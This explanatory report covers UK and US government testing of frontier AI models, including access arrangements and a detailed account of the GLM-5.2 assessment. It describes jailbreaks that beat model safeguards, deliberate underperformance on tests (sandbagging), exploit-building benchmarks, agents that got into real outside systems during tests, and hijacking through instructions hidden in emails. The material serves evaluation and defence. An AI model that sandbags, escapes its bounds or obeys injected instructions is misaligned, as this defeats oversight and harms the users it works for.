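# Government tests of frontier AI models: cyber, biological and safeguard assessments, and how they are kept up to date

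## What a government test of an AI model covers, and who carries it out

In a government test of an AI model, the staff of a public body measure what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. They report the result to ministers, usually to the developer, and sometimes to the public. These tests cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Governments began this work in 2023, and most of what the public knows about it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their security work centres on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, whether it helps people towards biological weapons, and how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

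### Abilities and safeguards

A cyber test measures how well a model can do an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, and moving from one machine to the next inside a network. All of this happens on computers, so testers can reproduce much of it on their own machines.

Biological tests use questions, written plans or harmless laboratory work, because it would be irresponsible to have a volunteer make a dangerous pathogen to check a model's advice. Many of these tests try to measure uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as the internet.

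Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Model-level safeguards are built in by training the model to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards surround the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Both are easier to get around in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The download doesn't include the developer's filters, and a user with some skill can retrain the model not to refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. A safeguard test measures how often testers find jailbreaks, or how much effort it takes them.

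Capability tests and safeguard tests need the same model in different states. A model that refuses every question about viruses will score zero on a virology test, whatever it knows. For a capability test, testers therefore want the filters off and, if the developer will supply it, a version of the model with little or no training to refuse. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Testing without safeguards also shows what capabilities someone would gain if they jailbroke or stole the model.

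Testers keep the filters on during a safeguard test because they want to know what an outsider would face. They attack the configuration that the public has or is about to get. Ordinary users may therefore be unable to get the help that earned a model a high score on a capability test, and a strong safeguard result does not show what a thief could do with the weights.

Switching protections off also creates risks. The UK's AI minister told Parliament that in the summer of 2026 several AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) got into real outside systems during tests or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

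### How a test proceeds

Testers start with a threat model, a description of who might do what harm and what now stands in the way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, treats a model's skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". According to the essay, how much AI adds depends on the money, expertise, equipment and materials an actor already has. Help with designing an experiment may mean little to a novice who has no laboratory and a good deal to a trained group that has one. A usable threat model therefore names the actor, the outcome, the bottleneck that the model might remove and the physical obstacles that would remain.

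Each task in a test stands in for something the testers cannot or should not do, and some tasks come closer to the real thing than others. Question sets are cheap and quick but measure only knowledge. Agent tasks, in which the model works with tools on a real piece of software, come closer. Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks, come closer still, as do trials in which people attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help. Both cost far more and can take months. A task may also cover only one step of a longer process. ExploitBench, one of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit once it has been given a vulnerability. A good score does not show that the model would have found the vulnerability, or known what to do inside the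 victim's network afterwards.

The terms of access determine which version of the model the testers get, which protections it has, how long they can use it, and whether they get it before or after its release. The developer of a closed model settles most of these terms in negotiation, while testers of an open-weight model download the files and decide for themselves.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, and it is probably the step that outsiders most often overlook. CSIS notes that the same model can do much better or worse depending on its prompts, its tools, the time it has and the skill of the person using it. Testers write instructions suited to the task, connect the model to a command line or a search tool, wrap it in software that lets it plan and retry, and set a computing budget. By May 2024, staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI)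 had built agents good enough for a top-three place on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). This effort matters because a model that fails to complete an attack may still have the ability to do so. The testers may not have found the way to draw it out, and a determined attacker with more time and money might. Test results, especially low ones, are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the elicitation.

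In many cyber tasks, a program scores the model by checking whether it has reached the goal, such as finding a hidden string of text on the target machine. An expert, or another model with a marking scheme, grades written answers in biology. A model's results can vary between attempts, so testers run each task several times and report a success rate with a margin of error; the Kimi K3 assessment shows 95% confidence intervals. Scores can still misrepresent a model's ability if it looked up the solution, exploited a fault in the test, or deliberately underperformed, which testers call sandbagging. AISI has experimented with ways to detect sandbagging and has also worked on analysing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, according to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

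A success rate of 40%, for example, means little without a baseline. Testers may compare it with the results of earlier models, which shows a trend, or with those of human experts on the same tasks. The best way to measure uplift is to compare a group of people who have the model with a group who don't. CSIS frames the underlying question as what risk the model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. A model can score well and still add little risk if it only explains what any textbook does.

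The last step is the report, and governments withhold more of their findings than academic researchers do. Detailed findings may go only to officials or to the developer, which can fix a weakness before release. A public version has to leave out anything that would help an attacker. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's list of the centre's news includes far fewer assessments, and most of the recent ones concern models from Chinese companies, so the published assessments are not a representative sample of the testing.

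### The two institutes

The UK's technology department had one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, joined the government in June 2023. The institute was formed around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. In a speech at Imperial College London, the AI minister said AISI had over a hundred technical experts by October 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

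The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. In a statement to Parliament, a minister said the new name better described the work the team had always done on serious risks with security implications, and stressed that this work did not include freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. AISI is a research organisation inside government. It can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but it has no power to grant or refuse a licence.

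The American body has changed its name twice. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI. It now appears as CAISSI in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which probably led to the latest change. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still use the old term. The centre's draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses the new one. The model assessments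 the centre published up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

The US centre's remit overlaps with AISI's but also includes a trade mission with no counterpart at AISI. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Executive Order 14409 governs a separate set of classified tests. The centre also assesses foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour, tracks international competition in AI, and represents American interests against what NIST calls burdensome foreign regulation.

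AISI and CAISI both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has published key practices and open questions for measurement, but it has no authority over developers. AISI and CAISI also work together directly, and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026.

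### Access by consent

For closed models, both institutes depend on voluntary agreements. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before and after release and for work in classified settings. Beaumont lists the British government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and its research partnership with Google DeepMind. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

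Voluntary access has worked better than a sceptic might have expected, since companies have kept handing over unreleased models that they were free to withhold. It is also fragile, because governments as well as developers can end it. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from access to frontier models. AISI, a British institute that mainly tests American models, had no way to insist on access for a time. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that AISI had since resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

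Testers can assess an open-weight model without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies. But once the weights are public, testers can warn users and governments about the problems they find, but it is too late for the developer to fix them before release.

### Developers' own tests and paid evaluators

Developers run many more tests than governments do. They have unlimited access to their models and know them best, but they also choose the tests, set the thresholds for what counts as dangerous and decide whether to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published describing this process against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with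 a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study graded written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score.

An outside evaluator under contract brings a fresh perspective and often specialist skill, but the developer pays it, and the contract determines what it sees and what it may publish. A government tester does not depend on the developer for income, and it can draw on intelligence and weapons specialists whom no private firm could consult. CAISI, the US centre, convenes experts from across the US government in a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and AISI's advisory board in 2024 included the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Government agencies may also use a test that a private company built. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks,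 through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must supply a risk management framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for such models. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out these duties and also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as for models no riskier than one already assessed.

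Article 92 of the Act gives the AI Office a legal power that AISI and CAISI lack. The Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model for that purpose. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this power and for fines on model providers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American states have focused on the developers' own procedures. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Illinois's SB 315, adopted in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit of a company differs from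 a government test of a model, and neither law gives CAISI a right of access.

The idea of a statutory AISI dates back to at least November 2024, when Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. But a year later, when asked in the House of Lords whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced amendments to a cyber security bill, but the ones he described deal with reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on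 AI regulation* reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill. AISI therefore still depends on the companies' agreement for access to closed models.

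## The first government tests, 2024 and 2025

AISI published its first test results in May 2024, six months after its launch. The models it tested could solve hacking puzzles written for high school students but few harder ones. In 2025 AISI tested a model that completed some tasks meant for people with ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Most of the early scores are therefore out of date, although they remain useful as a baseline.

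### Five unnamed models

In April 2024 AISI tested five publicly available large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that the results were partial and outsiders could not tell whether AISI had tested the companies' latest versions.

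The chemistry and biology test consisted of more than 600 private questions written by experts. Some covered textbook biology, while others required laboratory experience, knowledge of particular papers or an understanding of laboratory robots. Some were worded as a novice might ask them and contained misconceptions that the model had to notice. The models answered in their own words. For comparison, people with PhDs or relevant work experience answered some of the same questions, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most of the models did about as well as these experts.

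Another model graded the answers. AISI checked this grader against human experts and found that it marked wrong answers as correct less than 1% of the time, but was less reliable on partly correct answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement between the grader and humans was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among humans. The Yellow model scored below the experts mainly because the grader marked so many of its answers as incomplete, so that result is less certain than the others. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models were well ahead of PhD-level experts on this kind of question.

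The cyber test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". AISI took 83 challenges from a competition for high school students and 12 from one for university students. It also developed 10 private ones, in case the public challenges and their solutions were in the models' training data. Each model had a command line, a programming tool and three attempts per challenge. The most capable models solved more than half of the high school challenges. On the university challenges, they could sometimes work out what an unfamiliar program did, but they made no progress on other types of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so exposure to the public challenges in training probably doesn't explain the scores.

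AISI also had three of the models work as agents on software tasks. Green completed under 10% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of these but none of the long tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours. They made good plans at first, but then tested their work too little or failed to correct early mistakes. By mid-2025 the best models could complete more than 40% of AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour.

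For the safeguard test, AISI put harmful questions to four of the models, first plainly and then with a simple attack designed for each model. Without an attack, most models rarely complied, though Green answered up to 28% of the questions in a private set. With an attack, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, which suggests that the harmful answers could be accurate too. The finding that every model was vulnerable to attack has held up better than the others. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, although the best-defended ones took an expert hours to break.

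### Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The spring exercise came too late to influence the release of the models it covered. In the autumn of 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested two models before their public release. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes ran separate tests, discussed their methods with each other, and gave the developers their initial findings before release. They published summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* in December, along with long technical reports.

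According to the technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first tried the tests on a separate set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults in the setup, and adjusted the prompts and tools before running the full set. For comparison, they also tested the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every model on every test. When the institutes tested o1, they added the upgraded Claude to these reference models. They said they had "a limited period" of access to each model but did not give the number of days.

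| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

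The cyber figures are the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. In the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the best human result so far.

Most of these differences are small compared with the margins of error. The clearest advance was on the American cyber challenges, where o1 solved every challenge the other models solved and three more in cryptography. The challenges came from professional-level competitions, so US AISI knew how long the first human team to solve each one had taken. No model in either exercise solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes.

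The British apprentice-level scores come from only 13 or 14 tasks, so one more success adds seven or eight percentage points. The upgraded Claude scored 36% in the first exercise and 46% in the second. The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is also inconsistent. It gives o1's score at this level as 46% in the opening summary but 36% in the detailed results, and the published summary also gives 36%.

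AISI examined some of the tasks that Claude had failed to find out how much help it would need. One task required exploiting three vulnerabilities. Claude consistently found two, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to complete the central part of the task. This kind of probing gives more information about how useful a model would be to a skilled person than a pass or fail result does.

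Only US AISI published biology results. It used five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical biological research. Claude scored well below human experts on three of the sets and level with them on questions about data tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it had software for analysing the sequences. In the o1 exercise, US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce its own answer, and scores generally fell. The multiple-choice format had probably inflated scores, because models could rule out wrong options without knowing the right one. US AISI remained uncertain what o1's biology scores meant for real-world risk.

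The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude, and both got past them in most cases. AISI reused an attack it had developed against the June version. On a public set of harmful requests, the upgraded model complied with 78% on the first attempt, compared with 99% for the older model, but it complied with 98% within five attempts. The upgrade therefore helped a little, but it made almost no difference against an attacker willing to retry. AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

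Both technical reports list many limitations. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and AISI tried only one agent design in its cyber tests. The institutes expected users to find ways to improve the models' performance after release. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these faults and reran the full set of tests, but AISI could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had. Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release.

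That autumn the two institutes also ran a pilot test of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B with their counterpart in Singapore. According to NIST, they knew two of the three benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning the best models scored too high to be told apart. They used those benchmarks anyway because the purpose was to learn how to run a test together.

### The cyber trend to the end of 2025

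The Frontier AI Trends Report brought together two years of AISI's testing on more than 30 models, the latest of them from October 2025. The cyber results use the difficulty scale from the joint tests. The people who create or adapt a task propose a level for each skill it requires, such as finding vulnerabilities or working across a network, and a researcher at AISI then checks the levels for consistency. A level describes the person who should be able to solve the task:

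- A technical non-expert, such as a software engineer, knows little about cybersecurity.
- An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in the field.
- A practitioner has three to ten years.
- An expert has at least ten years and deep knowledge of several areas.

The 2024 version of the scale had two more levels, for nation-state hackers, but AISI had no tasks at those levels. The levels are matters of judgment. In the Trends Report, for example, an apprentice has one to three years' experience according to the glossary but less than a year according to the summary.

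On apprentice-level tasks, the best models' average success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in late 2025. The later figure is not directly comparable with the 46% that Claude scored in December 2024, because the joint tests counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, while the Trends Report averages over all attempts. A model that solved half of the tasks, each only once in ten attempts, would score 50% by the first method and 5% by the second.

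In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks. AISI did not name the model or the tasks. Models still struggled with multi-stage attacks in a simulated network.

AISI also asked experts to estimate how long a skilled person would need for each cyber task, then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It took this method from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster.

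Two other facts suggest that the trend figures are too low. After AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, but AISI doesn't make this effort for every model it tests. For some older models, AISI tested an updated version but plotted the score at the original release date, which makes the early models look better and the improvement since then look smaller.

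The figures also cover models only up to October 2025. By July 2026, AISI and CAISI were running different tests on newer models, including the ExploitBench tests of Kimi K3.

### Criticism of access and secrecy

British MPs were among the first critics. In May 2024 the House of Commons science and technology committee was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test models before release, Computer Weekly reported. The committee asked the government to disclose which models AISI had tested, what it had found and what the developers had changed as a result. Its chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to a press release carried by Wired-Gov. That October AISI stated in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had run several pre-release tests.

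The joint reports later that year met part of the committee's request by naming the models and giving detailed findings. The published summaries do not mention any changes that Anthropic or OpenAI made in response. The government also did not commit to naming every model. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The AI minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

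Other critics doubted that the access was deep or long enough. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a mid-2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that AISI seemed to have had only shallow access to the first version of that model, and that users with more time might draw out dangerous abilities the testers had missed. The claim about access was a guess based on what Anthropic had left out of its documentation. The joint reports later acknowledged the broader point that people with more time might find more.

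In the same October 2024 post, AISI explained how it planned to deal with short access to models. It would start with automated tests, which take a few days, and add one or two weeks of manual work if the first results were worrying. The most serious cases would get several weeks of testing, including attacks by experts and possibly trials with human volunteers. To save time, AISI would design its tests and draft the report before it received the model. It also asked developers for versions without safeguards and for the ability to train models further. More than a year later, the Trends Report acknowledged that AISI often still could not train models further.

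Testing periods do not seem to have grown longer since then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects figures from developers' documents, using an AI model and spot checks. AISI had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such tests. Testers can do more in a short period if they prepare, but preparation could not have revealed o1's trouble with tools, which the testers discovered only once they had the model.

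*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) set out AISI's role in February 2024, and AISI has defended its voluntary terms and secrecy as part of that role. According to a summary by the trade association techUK (2024), AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and it regards itself as an extra layer of oversight rather than a regulator. When an MP or peer asked in October 2025 about making pre-release tests compulsory, the minister pointed to AISI's voluntary work with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (2025).

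The joint reports of 2024 let readers compare named models task by task. The Trends Report covers many more models but names none of them in its results, so outsiders cannot check AISI's trend against what they know about particular models. Keeping the test questions confidential is easy to justify, because a developer could train a model on them, but the case for withholding the names of models that are already public is weaker.

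## A full published assessment: GLM-5.2, July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the clearest public example of a complete government test suite. It covers an open-weight model's hacking skill, its resistance to attackers and how readily it helps with harmful requests, and it gives the settings and the formula behind the scores. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July.

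CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but put it further behind the leading American models than Axios or Z.ai did. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

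### Setting up the model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's online service, where results might have differed, especially on safeguards. It chose a compressed version of the model, in which each number takes up less memory, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had weakened the model, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. In the mathematics tests, it also used instructions that Z.ai supplied. Scores were 5–10% lower without them.

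For the capability tests, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models whose system-level safeguards were off. All the models kept their model-level safeguards, so occasional refusals could still have lowered scores. For the hijacking and safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with filters on, and the Chinese open-weight models without added filters, as someone running them locally would. These tests fairly compare what users face, but they don't measure how much of the difference comes from the models' training.

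### Exploit development

The hardest cyber test was *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. An attacker might do the same after a patch comes out but before everyone has installed it.

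Many earlier tests counted a crash as success, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. ExploitBench instead has 16 milestones, called flags, in five tiers:

- reaching the faulty code (two flags)
- triggering the bug (three flags)
- gaining some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain damage (four flags)
- getting past the sandbox to the rest of the program's memory (five flags)
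- taking over the program, up to the point of running the attacker's own code (two flags)

A program checks each flag using random values that change between runs, so a model can't earn a flag just by printing the right answer or claiming success.

CAISI's score is the percentage of available flags that a model captures across all 41 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected users, scored 57.2. A model can capture flags without exploiting the vulnerability, so these scores are not the share of vulnerabilities that each model exploited. If all 16 flags apply to every vulnerability, a model that only reached the faulty code each time would score 12.5. One that also captured every flag for triggering the bugs would score about 31. GLM-5.2's score falls between these two, though it may have got further on some vulnerabilities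 and captured no flags on others.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploit development) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | no score |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (cyber puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimated) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
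| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |

All scores are percentages. The standard errors are about one point on ExploitBench, three on CTF-Archive Diamond, three to five on PortBench and two on the others.

Lee and Brumley's own results, from May 2026, cover nine models. Each model had three runs at each vulnerability, with up to 300 turns per run, and its best result counted. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one vulnerability and only when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, triggered 13 of the vulnerabilities, gained some control of memory on three and never got past the sandbox.

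CAISI rebuilt the test in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, and switched on automatic nudges, which in Lee and Brumley's version are messages urging a model to continue when it stops early or to submit what it has. The nudges helped some models and hurt others. With them, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory on 22 vulnerabilities instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16. A different setting might therefore have changed the order of models with similar scores. Later in July, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark, up from 21.4%, and NIST did not explain the change. Neither problem comes close to explaining the 36-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview.

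### Capture-the-flag puzzles and other capability tests

The second cyber test, CTF-Archive Diamond, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University, each scored pass or fail. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro only part of the set and estimated the rest of its score statistically.

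GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on these puzzles, though within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench. Skill at puzzles and skill at building exploits clearly overlap, but a model's rank on one doesn't reliably predict its rank on the other.

Britain's AISI reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's cyber ability using 70 of its own tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The result held at all four difficulty levels, from technical non-expert to expert. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on longer simulated attacks, but AISI considers that weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their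 performance.

CAISI's software tests are relevant to Z.ai's claim about coding. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of bugs from real software projects, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, about 12 points below Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which requires models to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8. It also did significantly worse there than Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai chose for comparison. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so the tasks should not be in any model's training data. Private tests are also a useful check because developers tend to report the public tests on which their models do well.

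On science questions and school competition mathematics, the scores were too close to separate the models clearly. On one mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. A reader who saw only these results would conclude that GLM-5.2 had caught up.

### Turning the scores into one scale

CAISI combines the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use the method to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

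p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, θ − δ is zero and p is 50%. The more a model's ability exceeds the task's difficulty, the closer p gets to 100%. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the test results. Because the method accounts for each task's difficulty, it can compare models that were given partly different tests, as long as enough tests overlap. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and made a separate scale for cyber.

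The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ), so a fixed increase in ability always multiplies them by the same amount. In its charts, CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

If one model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. A model 200 points higher has odds of about 3.16 to 1, the square root of ten, and solves it about 76% of the time.

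In its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. By the formula, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and GPT-5.5 about 93%. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 1% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 12% of the time. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 can therefore mean a difference of 11 percentage points or 51, depending on the task.

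This version of item response theory assumes that one kind of ability accounts for success on every task. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well, but the GLM-5.2 data don't always fit the assumption. If it held, the more able of two models would do better on every test, apart from chance. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench, and both differences are larger than chance would normally produce. Both tests are about software, so even a separate score for each field would hide some of a model's strengths and weaknesses. CAISI also describes the method only for tasks that a model either solves or fails, and doesn't explain how it handles PortBench and ExploitBench, which give partial credit.

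### Agent hijacking

The remaining tests concern what other people can make GLM-5.2 do. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the one set by its user, who is the victim of the attack.

CAISI's private benchmark, HijackEval, puts the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For GLM-5.2, the testers used four malicious tasks and hid the instructions in each of the three kinds of data. They started with 31 publicly available attacks and, as a real attacker would, kept the most successful one for each combination of model, task and kind of data. They chose it using practice scenarios, then measured how often it worked on new ones.

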